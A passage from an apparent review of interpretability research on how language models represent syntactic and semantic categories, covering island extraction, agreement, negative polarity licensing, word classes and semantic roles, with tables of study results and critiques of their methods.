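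|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| woke up and thought of | 5.79 | 6.35 | 6.86 | 7.06 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |

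The models clearly separate good phrases from bad ones, but it is less clear whether they reproduce the finer gradations. Among the eight good phrases the study lists with scores, the correlation with human ratings works out to about 0.1 for GPT-2, 0.5 for Qwen2 and 0.7 for Pythia. Eight phrases with similar ratings are too few to show whether the models capture these gradations, but a high correlation over the whole range could come mostly from the difference between the best and worst phrases.

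### One mechanism, blocked to different degrees

A model might handle "looked down and saw" with the mechanism it uses for ordinary questions, or it might have learned such phrases separately. To find out, Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS to learn directions from plain embedded questions, then applied them to the 33 coordinated phrases. The higher a phrase's wh-licensing score, the larger the effect of the directions, and this correlation was high at every position in the phrase. They conclude that the ordinary filler-gap mechanism is active in all these sentences, but that something blocks it to varying degrees.

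The correlation is less surprising than it looks. Exchanging the model's entire state at the last word in the last layer would have given the altered run exactly the source's probabilities. ODDS would then equal the wh-licensing score, apart from the base of the logarithm. Any direction that carries a constant share of the filler information will therefore have an effect proportional to that score. Still, the result counts against a separate mechanism for coordinated phrases. If there were one, a direction learned from ordinary questions would have little effect even in "looked down and saw".

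Exchanges early in a sentence give the best evidence of blocking. The model's state at "what" is the same whether "looked down and saw" or "baked cookies and won" follows, because it depends only on the words up to that point. If the same exchange at "what" has a large effect in one sentence and a small effect in the other, the later words must cause the difference.

The researchers next looked for a direction that controls the blocking. They chose eight phrases that people and models both accept and eight that both reject. In each run, they trained on six of each and tested on the remaining four. The base was always a bad sentence, such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won", and the source was a good one, such as "I saw what she looked down and saw". A successful exchange makes the model predict a full stop after "won", as if the extraction were acceptable.

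The exchanges worked on the phrases held out of training. The researchers measured where every phrase, including those with middling ratings, lies along the learned directions. These positions correlated strongly with the models' wh-licensing scores and with the human ratings. The researchers call the mechanism a "causal drawbridge", which connects the island to the rest of the sentence or cuts it off.

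Two things limit this result. The researchers only made exchanges from good sentences into bad ones, because a bad sentence has no correct continuation to train on. They therefore showed that they could enable extraction, but not that they could block it. The correlation also includes the phrases used in training, which lie at the two extremes. A separate correlation for the phrases in between would better show whether the direction follows the gradient.

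The exchanges had some effect from the first verb on, although the researchers had expected the blocking to happen mainly at the last verb, where it becomes clear whether extraction is possible. In GPT-2 the effect was already strong at the word after the first verb ("down" or "cookies"), while in the other two models it stayed weak until the last verb. GPT-2, at least, seems to rely heavily on the first verb phrase.

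### A hypothesis about "and"

After these comparisons with human ratings, Boguraev and Mahowald used the model to look for a new idea about English. They cut books from Project Gutenberg into pieces of eight tokens, ran 100,000 of them through GPT-2, and recorded where each lay along the blocking direction at the position of "and" in layer 6.

They found pieces such as "he had crept up and stolen" and "men look up and see" near the good end, and "meat and bread" and "books and papers" near the bad end. Some pieces had something else in place of "and", such as "to" in "sat down to make" at the good end, and "or", "nor" and commas in lists at the bad end. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 represents "and" differently when it links stages of one event than when it lists things, and that people may do the same.

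Ross had a similar intuition. He proposed that "went to the store and bought" comes from the same underlying structure as "went to the store to buy", so it only looks like coordination and the constraint doesn't apply. Later linguists argued convincingly against this derivation. Ross's proposal also makes the difference all or nothing, whereas under the new hypothesis the meaning of "and" varies by degree.

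Kehler (2002), in *Coherence, Reference, and the Theory of Grammar*, explains the exceptions by how the coordinated phrases are related. Extraction is impossible when the phrases are merely parallel, but possible when they form a natural sequence or a cause and its effect. The texts at the two ends of GPT-2's direction broadly fit this division.

Some of the human ratings fit Kehler's account less well. "Ate candy and developed" and "loved painting and enrolled in" most naturally describe a cause and its effect, as when someone develops a toothache or enrols in a class. Extraction should therefore be possible, but people rated these examples 2.11 and 2.00. Something besides the connection between the joined phrases must be lowering the ratings.

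### Could surface cues be enough?

One candidate is the object in the first phrase. After "what did she eat", a reader is likely to take "what" as the thing eaten, and has to revise that reading on reaching "candy". This doesn't happen after "what did she wake up". In the blocking experiment, all eight bad phrases have an object after the first verb, and none of the eight good ones do. A model could therefore sort all sixteen correctly without representing events.

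Boguraev and Mahowald found that a classifier could predict whether extraction from a coordinated phrase was good or bad even from GloVe's context-free word vectors. They tested it on each phrase in turn, after training it on the others. It was right for 12 of the 16 phrases (75%) when given only the first verb's vector, and for all 16 when given the average vector of the whole first verb phrase. Testing on held-out phrases in the DAS experiment doesn't rule out that DAS relied on such word-level differences, because the held-out good and bad phrases differ in the same way as the training ones.

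The hypothesis about "and" has the same problem. In seven of the eight good phrases, the word before "and" is an adverb or particle such as "up", "down" or "back", while in all the bad ones it belongs to an object. The direction may reflect only that difference. Fragments such as "walking back and forth" and "fingers went in and out" also lie near the good end, even though their "and" doesn't link stages of an event. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out surface cues such as transitivity, and describe the analysis as qualitative and noisy.

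There is evidence that surface cues don't fully explain people's judgments. Fergus and Goldberg analysed data from 615 participants and controlled for how common the first phrase was and whether it had an object. The absence of an object was a strong cue, raising ratings of questions by about one point more than ratings of plain sentences. But seeing the sentence as one event still helped, by about a third of a point for each standard deviation. They also changed people's ratings by capitalising a word in the preceding sentence, an effect that cues within the question can't explain because the questions were identical. Emphasis on the thing the question asked about raised ratings by 0.25 points, and emphasis on something in the other phrase lowered them by 0.31.

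Comparable evidence about models' internal states is missing. In the talk *When the functions of constructions clash*, Goldberg reports that a large language model's answers to explicit questions about what constructions do also predict acceptability ratings, including for coordinated verb phrases. This shows that the model can make the relevant judgements when asked, but not that it uses them to predict a gap.

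Boguraev and Mahowald suggest testing the idea in people with a priming experiment on whether readers process "went out and got" more like "riding up to him" than like "drank whiskey and ate". They also suggest tracking eye movements to see whether the first verb phrase changes what readers expect later. The priming comparison would need different examples, because "went out" and "riding up" both contain a particle, while "drank whiskey" has an object.

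A better design would keep the words the same and change only the context. "She went upstairs and called her mother" describes one event if her phone was upstairs, and two if it answers "What did she do that evening?" If people represent "and" in two ways, they should find a following sentence with "to", such as "He sat down to write a letter", easier to process after the one-event version than after the two-event version. Researchers could give GPT-2 both contexts and check whether its state at "and" moves along the blocking direction. If the state didn't move, the direction would more likely reflect the words just before "and" than the kind of link "and" expresses.

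## Agreement and negative polarity: a category that holds together and one that does not

Linguists readily group "the boys are", "these books" and "the girls hurt themselves" as agreement. But they have argued for decades about what the contexts that license negative polarity items (NPIs), such as "any" and "ever", have in common. If models group sentences as linguists do, agreement should be the easier category to find.

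### Units shared by different types of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the 1% of units that respond most to each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP and counted how many each pair of phenomena shared. Two random sets of that size would share about 1% of their units. Phenomena within one type of agreement shared far more:

| Type of agreement | Example of an error | Average overlap within the type |
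|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | She bought this books | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb | The boys is here | 40.3% |
| Anaphor (a word like "herself") and antecedent | The girls hurt herself | 23.1% |

Phenomena from two types of agreement shared 15.3% to 23.2% of their units, while agreement and non-agreement phenomena shared 5.7% to 8.2%. In GPT-2 XL, where the top 1% is 768 units, a 23% overlap would be about 177 units, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

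Overlap between types is more informative than overlap within a type, because some phenomena of the same type are almost identical. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two sets of sentences that both test whether a determiner agrees with its noun and differ only in which of the two words changes.

Agreement was the exception among BLiMP's categories. Phenomena in the quantifier and irregular-form groups shared few units with one another, although the set of units for each phenomenon was stable. No unit belonged to all 67 sets, which counts against a general "grammar unit", though one in Gemma belonged to 52.

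A control experiment suggests that some of the overlap between types of agreement may have little to do with grammar. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but not ungrammatical, and located the units that responded to the odd words. Agreement units overlapped with these by 13.3%. The researchers conclude that agreement units respond mainly to grammar, because this is lower than the 15.3% overlap between types of agreement. But the difference is small, and 13.3% is well above the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. An agreement error usually consists of one word that doesn't fit, as does an odd noun or verb, so some of the shared units may respond to any ill-fitting word.

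### What removing the units establishes

Kumon and Yanaka describe this study as probing that does not verify a direct effect on the model's behaviour. According to the study's own abstract, the units causally support the models' grammar. Both descriptions are correct, but they concern different claims.

Setting a phenomenon's units to zero, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did, is a causal test. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs that had played no part in choosing the units, and repeated the test with different numbers of units and a different replacement value. These are the average losses, in percentage points:

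| Units removed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1%, set to the model's average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The selected units matter more than random ones in every row, but the margin is small in the last two. With 1% of units set to zero, only Gemma and Mistral lost more than 6 points.

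The experiment therefore shows that a phenomenon's units contribute to that phenomenon in some models. It does not show whether the units shared by two types of agreement contribute to either one. If subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement share 20% of their units, the entire loss of accuracy could come from removing the other 80%. The obvious next test is to remove the units chosen for determiner-noun agreement and measure accuracy on subject-verb agreement, then do the same with units chosen for an unrelated phenomenon.

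### How a plural subject affects its verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at the mechanism behind a single type of agreement. They used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to trace number from subject to verb in Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. They looked for features whose values differ between pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They then replaced a feature's value on the subject with its value in the other member of the pair, and measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs.

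The effect is a fraction of the normal difference between the two sentences:

strength = (preference after the exchange − preference before) / (partner's preference − preference before)

Suppose the preference for singular verbs is 3 after "The dog in the park" and −1 after "The dogs in the park". If exchanging one feature raises the second value to 1, its strength is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

The researchers also examined the initial token vectors of two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results for the most prominent plural feature in each model:

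| Sentence and exchange | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs in the park …", plural value to singular | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| "The dog in the park …", singular value to plural | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| "The man that the dogs …", plural value to singular | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| "The man that the dog …", singular value to plural | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama, removing the plural signal had a larger effect than adding it. In all three models, nearly all the features that mattered were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default, as linguists have long proposed for human languages. Only the second finding supports this conclusion for Llama.

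Finlayson and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that GPT-2's default verb form is plural, because its preference for the correct form was always stronger after plural subjects. This is weak evidence, since a model with a singular default could show the same pattern if plural subjects gave a strong enough signal.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found three routes by which information about the subject's number reaches the verb in Pythia. When the verb comes directly after its subject, the model predicts the verb at the subject itself, so attention doesn't need to move the information. When other words intervene, as in "The dogs in the park", attention can carry it from "dogs" to "park", where the model predicts the verb, either directly or through "in", the word after the subject. All three routes begin with much the same plural features on the noun, and they share some of the features that select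 the verb form.

This helps explain the two mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2 in 2021, one for adjacent words and one for separated words. A follow-up study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), found the same two patterns across layers regardless of language or architecture. If larger models resemble Pythia, the two mechanisms differ mainly in their middle stages and share much of their early and late ones. Finlayson and colleagues also found that different sentence structures share some of their most influential neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, similar structures shared more of them, most clearly in layer 21 of 24.

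The route through the next word also causes mistakes. In "The lawyers that the minister …", the next verb belongs to "minister" and should be singular. Pythia correctly marks "lawyers" as plural, but it copies that signal onto every word of the relative clause, which makes a plural verb more likely. When the researchers removed the feature carrying this signal from the last word, much of the interference disappeared.

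Another of their features shows why an intervention needs checking against the model's normal behaviour. Raising it at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees" consistently made the model favour plural verbs. In unaltered runs, however, its value follows the grammatical number of "dog" rather than "man", so the model does not use it to make the main verb agree.

The evidence for agreement as a category is therefore good but incomplete. Different types of agreement share more units than we would expect from chance or from comparisons with unrelated grammatical phenomena, and interventions confirm that number features control the verb. No experiment here shows that the same features control determiners and anaphors.

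### What allows "any" and "ever"

A licensor is a word or structure that makes an NPI acceptable. Licensing is partly structural, because the NPI has to be in the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence the licensor applies to. "No student that the teacher likes has ever complained" is acceptable, but "The student that no teacher likes has ever complained" is not, although both contain "no" before "ever". Explaining what makes something a licensor is harder.

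Ladusaw's answer is that licensors permit inferences from the general to the specific. "Mary didn't eat cookies" entails "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", but "Mary ate cookies" does not entail "Mary ate chocolate cookies". Linguists call contexts that permit this inference downward entailing, or downward monotone. According to studies cited in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021), the more plausible people find the inference in a context, the more acceptable they find an NPI there.

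Giannakidou's answer is that NPIs need a nonveridical context, meaning one that does not guarantee that the event happened. "Mary finally ate cookies" guarantees that Mary ate cookies, so "finally" is veridical. "Perhaps Mary ate cookies" and "Did Mary eat cookies?" do not guarantee this, so these contexts are nonveridical.

The two accounts agree about negation but disagree about other contexts:

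| Context | Downward entailing? | Nonveridical? | Licenses "any"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom didn't buy … | yes | yes | yes |
| Did Tom buy …? | not in the ordinary sense | yes | yes |
| Only Tom bought … | with an added assumption | no | yes |
| Perhaps Tom bought … | no | yes | no |
| Tom bought … | no | no | no |

"Only" needs an added assumption because "Only Tom bought fruit" does not guarantee that only Tom bought apples. Tom may have bought nothing but pears. If we assume that Tom bought apples, the inference is valid. Linguists call this weaker relation Strawson entailment, and many use it to classify "only" as downward-entailing.

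*Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (2018) gives "most" as another licensor that is not downward entailing, and concludes that no overarching theory of NPIs exists. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021) lists a third account, in which NPIs mark scope. NPIs also mix grammar and meaning in an unusual way. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual NPI benchmark, cites evidence that people react to a misplaced NPI as they do to a structural error, even though whether an NPI is allowed seems to depend on meaning.

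### A single category in a small recurrent network

Early evidence favoured a single mechanism. Jumelet and colleagues trained two-layer LSTMs on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text and tested them on nine types of licensing context, each paired with a similar context that does not license NPIs, such as "rarely" with "sometimes".

A probe trained on all nine types classified 97% of contexts correctly from the network's state just before the NPI. To see whether the types had anything in common, the researchers also trained probes on eight types and tested them on the ninth. They then measured how often the network gave the NPI a higher probability in the licensing context. Finally, they repeated that test with new networks, whose training text had no NPIs in the type of context under test. All the figures are percentages:

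| Context | Probe, context left out | Correct NPI preference | Correct preference, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs such as "rarely" | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| Conditionals | 81 | 80 | 65 |
| "No" before a noun | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| "Not" | 91 | 82 | 69 |
| "Only" | 94 | 84 | 74 |
| Quantifiers such as "every" | 78 | 79 | 69 |
| Embedded questions | 93 | 85 | 83 |
| Simple questions | 80 | 72 | 68 |
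| Superlatives | 66 | 76 | 72 |

The last column is the best evidence for a general category, because a network that had only memorised which licensors occur with NPIs should have scored about 50%. The lower scores also show that memorised combinations help, especially with conditionals and "not".

Jumelet and colleagues then compared the probe with the network's output weights. The network scores each possible next word by multiplying its state by a vector for that word. If the probe's direction is similar to the vector for "any", moving the state in that direction makes "any" more likely. They ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how similar their vectors were to the probe's direction, and the median rank of 11 NPIs was 9. With a probe trained only on simple questions, the median rank was 14,124, so simple questions fit the category poorly.

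The probe might only have found a signal that an NPI could come next. To rule this out, the researchers trained networks on text with every sentence containing an NPI removed. A new probe still classified 95% of contexts correctly, so the networks can learn the distinction without seeing an NPI.

These results are strong evidence that the LSTM groups licensing contexts together, though the researchers did not change its internal state. Why it does so is less clear. Jumelet and colleagues call the property monotonicity, but they count questions as downward monotone, which they are not in the ordinary sense. The labels therefore mark where NPIs are acceptable rather than where downward inferences are valid. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the network learned these inferences or some other property that the contexts share.

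### Different components, but perhaps a common direction

Kumon and Yanaka found no such unity for negative polarity in Pythia 1B, a transformer. They patched its components in eight licensing constructions, using pairs such as "No/The student", "if/while the guest" and "the fastest/fast kid", and measured the change in the probability of "any" or "ever".

The scores varied by construction. After "no", some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers, so information about the licensor reached the last word sooner. In conditionals and superlatives, different attention and MLP blocks scored highest at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the model has no single mechanism such as monotonicity, perhaps because each construction combines syntax and meaning differently.

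As with filler-gap sentences, they compared maps of scores without measuring their similarity numerically, and they show the NPI results for only one model. The NPI pairs are also less uniform than the filler-gap pairs. Replacing "fastest" with "fast" removes a comparison, while replacing "if" with "while" changes a condition into a time clause. Components that process these differences in meaning may also affect the probability of "any".

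*Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026) provides evidence that models represent something shared by the contexts that license "any". Tang computed one direction per layer by averaging each model's representations just before the object in sentences with negation, questions and conditionals, then subtracting the average for sentences that do not license "any". Removing these directions at every layer and position reduced the licensing of "any" under negation by 21% to 76%, more than removing random directions did, in all 11 models that passed an initial check. In eight of them, it also reduced licensing by "only", "the first to" and "regret", which Tang had not used to find the directions.

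Outperforming random directions is weak evidence, since most random directions have little effect. The result for the held-out contexts is more persuasive, and it is compatible with the patching result because different components can write information along the same direction. NPIs would then show the reverse of the pattern for filler-gap dependencies in Pythia, where the same few attention heads serve all seven constructions but a direction learned from one works unevenly in others. However, Tang did not test Pythia, so nobody has yet shown both patterns in the same model.

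### Does the missing mechanism count against the model, the method or the theory?

The evidence against the models is mainly behavioural. Tang measured how much a context raises the probability of "anything" relative to "those things", as a proportion of the effect of negation. The averages were 0.35 for "only", 0.54 for "the first to" and 0.25 for "regret". Yet when Tang asked three language models to rate the sentences, they gave "any" in these contexts about 4 out of 5, nearly as high as under negation. Human ratings would be a better standard, but the low averages suggest that the models' predictions only partly reflect the licensing of "any" in these contexts.

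Using different methods makes agreement and NPIs look more different than the evidence warrants. The best evidence for shared agreement units is a count of overlapping units, while the best evidence against a shared NPI mechanism comes from activation patching. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied one method to both, and the three agreement groups still stood out from all the others, including NPI licensing. They also found that agreement mainly involves the outputs of MLP blocks, and NPI licensing mainly attention. They suggest this split reflects the difference between local and long-distance relations. If so, part of the contrast between the two categories may come from the distance between words.

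Ladusaw and Giannakidou make claims about which contexts license NPIs, and neither requires the same components to process every context. A model can recognise negation from one word, but it needs word order to recognise many questions and an ending such as "-est" to recognise many superlatives. We should therefore expect different components in the early layers even if the model has a single licensing category. The differences at the last word are more of a problem for the idea of a single category, because the model should have combined the information by then.

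There may also be more than one licensing category. Mandarin "shénme" ("what") can mean "something", but only in certain contexts. Linguists have proposed that nonveridical contexts license this meaning, so it should be acceptable after "perhaps", unlike English "any". All 11 models followed this pattern. Adverbs meaning "perhaps", "surely" and "apparently" licensed "shénme" at 0.42 to 2.33 times the strength of negation, while their English equivalents had almost no effect on "any" (−0.26 to 0.15). Removing the English direction reduced Mandarin licensing under negation in only four models. In four of the 11, removing the Mandarin direction had no detectable effect either, so the method can't show whether those models have a shared mechanism.

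On this evidence, the missing mechanism counts against the idea that one set of components handles all NPI licensing, but it barely counts against either semantic account. Linguists have not managed to define a unified category, so it would be unfair to fault a model for lacking one. The target is clearer for agreement, since there is little doubt that a singular subject should take "is".

An inference experiment could show whether the direction Tang found is related to downward entailment. Researchers could remove the direction and ask the model whether "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". As a control, they could ask whether the same sentence implies "It is false that Mary ate cookies", an inference that depends on negation but not on replacing a general term with a specific one. If only the first judgement got worse, the direction would probably represent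 something like downward entailment. If neither got worse, it would more likely mark the contexts in which "any" tends to occur.

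## Word classes and semantic roles

The rules behind agreement and filler-gap dependencies refer to simpler categories. A linguist must know which words are verbs before saying that a verb agrees with its subject. To tell "The lion ate the gazelle" from "The gazelle ate the lion", a listener must know which animal is the agent (the one that acts) and which is the patient (the one the action affects). Researchers have found evidence of nouns, verbs, agents and patients as categories in language models, but rarely a single component for each, even though we might expect one for categories this basic.

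### A group of features for each word class

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for word classes among 131,072 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from a late layer of Llama 3 8B. Their text was a treebank, a collection in which every word carries a grammatical label. It has about 252,000 words and punctuation marks, sorted into 17 classes. The analysis had four steps:

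1. Salience: for each class, a classifier learns to separate its words from all others by giving each feature a weight. The researchers rank the features with positive weights from highest to lowest.
2. Coverage: they go down the ranking until at least one of the features so far is active on 95% of the words in the class. If the first feature is active on 80% of conjunctions, the first two together cover 91% and the first three cover 96%, the group has three features.
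3. Compact classification: they pool the groups and train a new classifier to choose among all 17 classes using only these features.
4. Held-out validation: they check whether each group is active on words of its class in new text.

The table shows the size of each group. The last column shows how many of the 17 groups, on average, have an active feature on a word of that class, calculated from the study's scores on new text. If each group responded only to its own class, this number would be about 1.

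| Class | Type | Features in group | Groups active on a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | open | 81 | 3.1 |
| Adverb | open | 72 | 4.4 |
| Proper noun | open | 60 | 3.6 |
| Verb | open | 52 | 3.1 |
| Interjection | open | 38 | 9.9 |
| Noun | open | 34 | 2.8 |
| Auxiliary verb | closed | 28 | 3.2 |
| Pronoun | closed | 20 | 4.3 |
| Subordinating conjunction | closed | 17 | 4.4 |
| Preposition | closed | 16 | 2.8 |
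| Numeral | closed | 12 | 2.9 |
| Determiner | closed | 11 | 2.8 |
| Particle | closed | 8 | 3.1 |
| Coordinating conjunction | closed | 4 | 3.7 |
| Unclassifiable word | other | 82 | 6.0 |
| Symbol | other | 26 | 3.0 |
| Punctuation | other | 7 | 2.8 |

The pooled groups contain 498 features, 12% of which belong to more than one class. Using only these features, the classifier was right 87% of the time, compared with 88% for a classifier using every feature. When the researchers replaced half of the 498 with random features, accuracy fell to 69%, and to 24% when they replaced all of them.

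Bondielli and colleagues conclude that a word class corresponds to a group of features rather than a single feature, and that these groups are stable but only partly specific to their classes. On new text, the noun group was active on 95% of nouns and the determiner group on 98% of determiners, but a typical noun also activated about two other groups. Some of this overlap makes linguistic sense because nouns and proper nouns occur in similar positions in a sentence, and a word like "drink" can be a noun or a verb.

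### Classes of words or lists of words

Open classes, which readily gain new members, need 56 features on average, while closed classes, which are small and nearly fixed, need about 15. Two studies of individual neurons had found a similar contrast before SAEs were in use. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) found that translation models spread information about nouns, verbs and adjectives over several dozen neurons, while some narrower classes needed fewer than ten. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that function words needed fewer neurons than nouns.

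Bondielli and colleagues advise against inferring that a model has a sharper concept of "determiner" than of "noun". Their reason is that English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, so four features could cover them even if each responded to a single word. The contrast also depends on the layer. In layer 2, nouns needed only 12 features and prepositions 71, the reverse of the order near the output. Another SAE might also divide the classes differently, given how much features vary between training runs.

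The same doubt applies to the classes as a whole, because the features might only identify individual words. To test this, the researchers gave each distinct word a random class and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. The control does show that the classifier can't simply memorise arbitrary labels. But a classifier trained on Llama's initial word vectors, before any layer has processed the sentence, was also right 88% of the time. Those vectors are the same for "drink" in "the drink" and "to drink", so a classifier can reach most of this accuracy without information about how a sentence uses a word. The features' overall score is therefore no evidence that they encode that information. A score for ambiguous words alone would be more informative.

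Bondielli and colleagues point out that no step in their study was causal. They changed nothing inside the model, so the groups show only that word classes are readable, the weakest of the three strengths of match. An intervention could use the ambiguous words. After "I like to drink", a model should predict something drinkable, and after "I like the drink", a full stop or a phrase such as "you made". If swapping the values of the noun and verb groups at "drink" also swapped these predictions, the model would be using the groups as word classes.

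Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, studied the class of the next word rather than the current one, which comes a little closer to showing how the model uses word class. For each unfinished sentence, they estimated how much every MLP neuron in Llama 3 8B contributed to the model's prediction. They then kept the neurons that contributed unusually often to nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. These neurons were in all 32 layers, so here too each class was associated with a set of neurons rather than a single one. A classifier could reliably identify the class of a newly predicted word from the list of these neurons that contributed most to the prediction.

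### Similar structure or similar meaning

Semantic roles are harder to identify from individual words, since "lawyer" can be an agent or a patient. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, therefore compared whole sentences. They wrote 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly be the agent, and made four variants of each. They tested BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, none of them fine-tuned. They represented each sentence by the model's internal state at the final full stop, or in BERT at a special token that stands for the whole input. They measured the similarity of a pair of sentences by the cosine of the angle between their representations, which is 1 if they point the same way. They also asked about 120 students to rate the similarity of the same pairs from 1 to 100.

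| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Similarity rank, all four models | Similarity rank, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | 1 | 3–4 (tied) |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | 2 | 1–2 (tied) |
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | 3 | 1–2 (tied) |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | 4 | 3–4 (tied) |

For people, the passive sentence with the same meaning was much closer to the original than the active sentence with the opposite meaning. In all four models, the active sentence was closer. Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more strongly than semantic roles do.

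Shared words may explain part of this. The reversed sentence contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The models also placed "The author saved the lawyer" closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which matches the original in syntax and roles but uses different words.

More importantly, a low rank doesn't mean that the role information is missing. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, the first being 3 for active and −3 for passive sentences, and the second 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is:

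- original (3, 1) and reversed active (3, −1): cosine = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8
- original (3, 1) and passive with the same roles (−3, 1): cosine = (−9 + 1) / 10 = −0.8

Overall similarity follows the syntax, but the second number identifies the agent perfectly, so a model could use that number to answer every question about who saved whom.

### Roles in attention heads

Denning and colleagues anticipated this and ran a second experiment to look for roles in any part of the representation. In simple sentences, a classifier can succeed with a trick, such as comparing the order of the nouns and checking for "by", so they used 12 structures, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". Each structure also had a version with the man and woman reversed. With 50 sets of nouns, this made 1,200 sentences.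 The classifier received the difference between two sentences' representations and had to tell whether the roles were the same or reversed. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

Most scores were below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its scores ranged from 32% to nearly 100% depending on which structures were left out.

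The researchers then gave a classifier the attention weights between the main words of each sentence, one head at a time. They could do this only with BERT, because words in the other models can't attend to later words. The classifier did well with several of BERT's 144 heads. With the best one, it was right 79% of the time, and its accuracy varied little between structures. In this head, both the verb and the word "milk" attended more to the agent than to the recipient (the woman in the first example, whom the study counts as the patient). This was true for most structures, regardless of where the two nouns appeared.

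For comparison, 70% of human participants rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles. The participants judged similarity and weren't asked to identify agents, so this result doesn't show that the head identifies agents better than people do.

The heads' success also shows that BERT's hidden units carry role information, even though the classifier did not find it in the single token that stands for the sentence. An attention head calculates its weights from the representations of the two words involved, so if the verb attends to the agent whatever the sentence structure, the representations of the verb and the nouns must already contain information that distinguishes the agent. That information may be in a form that appears only when the head compares two words. Testing whether BERT uses what this head provides would require an intervention.

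### Removing agent neurons

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) intervened on single neurons. They trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters in their transformer layers, on Wikipedia text. The test was to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in sentences such as "The dog took a long walk in the park".

Researchers first froze the trained layers and trained only the word vectors and a simple output layer on the task. These models scored 12 to 19 points higher than the same models with untrained layers. When the researchers also froze nearly all the word vectors, only the two larger models still scored higher, by about 3 to 4 points. Word prediction therefore taught the layers something about roles, but less than the first comparison suggests.

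Next, they picked out the neurons whose activity best distinguished agents from other roles, up to 20 per layer. They set these neurons' weights to zero, trained the whole model on the questions, and measured its score on questions about agents:

| Transformer parameters | Score with agent neurons | Score without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2.9 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| 3.2 million | 13.4 | 11.5 | −1.9 |
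| 18.9 million | 12.5 | 14.4 | +1.9 |
| 56.7 million | 9.6 | 24.0 | +14.4 |

Removing the neurons hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations. Only interference could explain the gain, since redundancy could explain only why removing neurons does no harm.

These results are fragile. Each comes from one training run, and the scores are very low for models that reached 45 to 66 on the full set of questions elsewhere in the study. The published scores and changes are all multiples of 1/104, which is consistent with a test of 104 agent questions, each marked right or wrong. If so, the changes in the three smaller models amount to two or three questions each.

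A replication on existing models is more reliable, because it ran each test five times and did not retrain the models after removing neurons. Removing agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small and 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium. It lowered the score by 8.3 points in Pythia 70M and 1.5 in Pythia 160M, and raised it by 0.5 in Pythia 410M, though that gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. These results are solid evidence that agent neurons matter less in larger models, but the evidence that removing them helps is weak.

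Larger models still represent the category. A classifier could identify semantic roles slightly better from GPT-2 Medium than from GPT-2 Small, even though removing the agent neurons hardly affected GPT-2 Medium. The effect of removing those neurons therefore doesn't show which model represents agents better.

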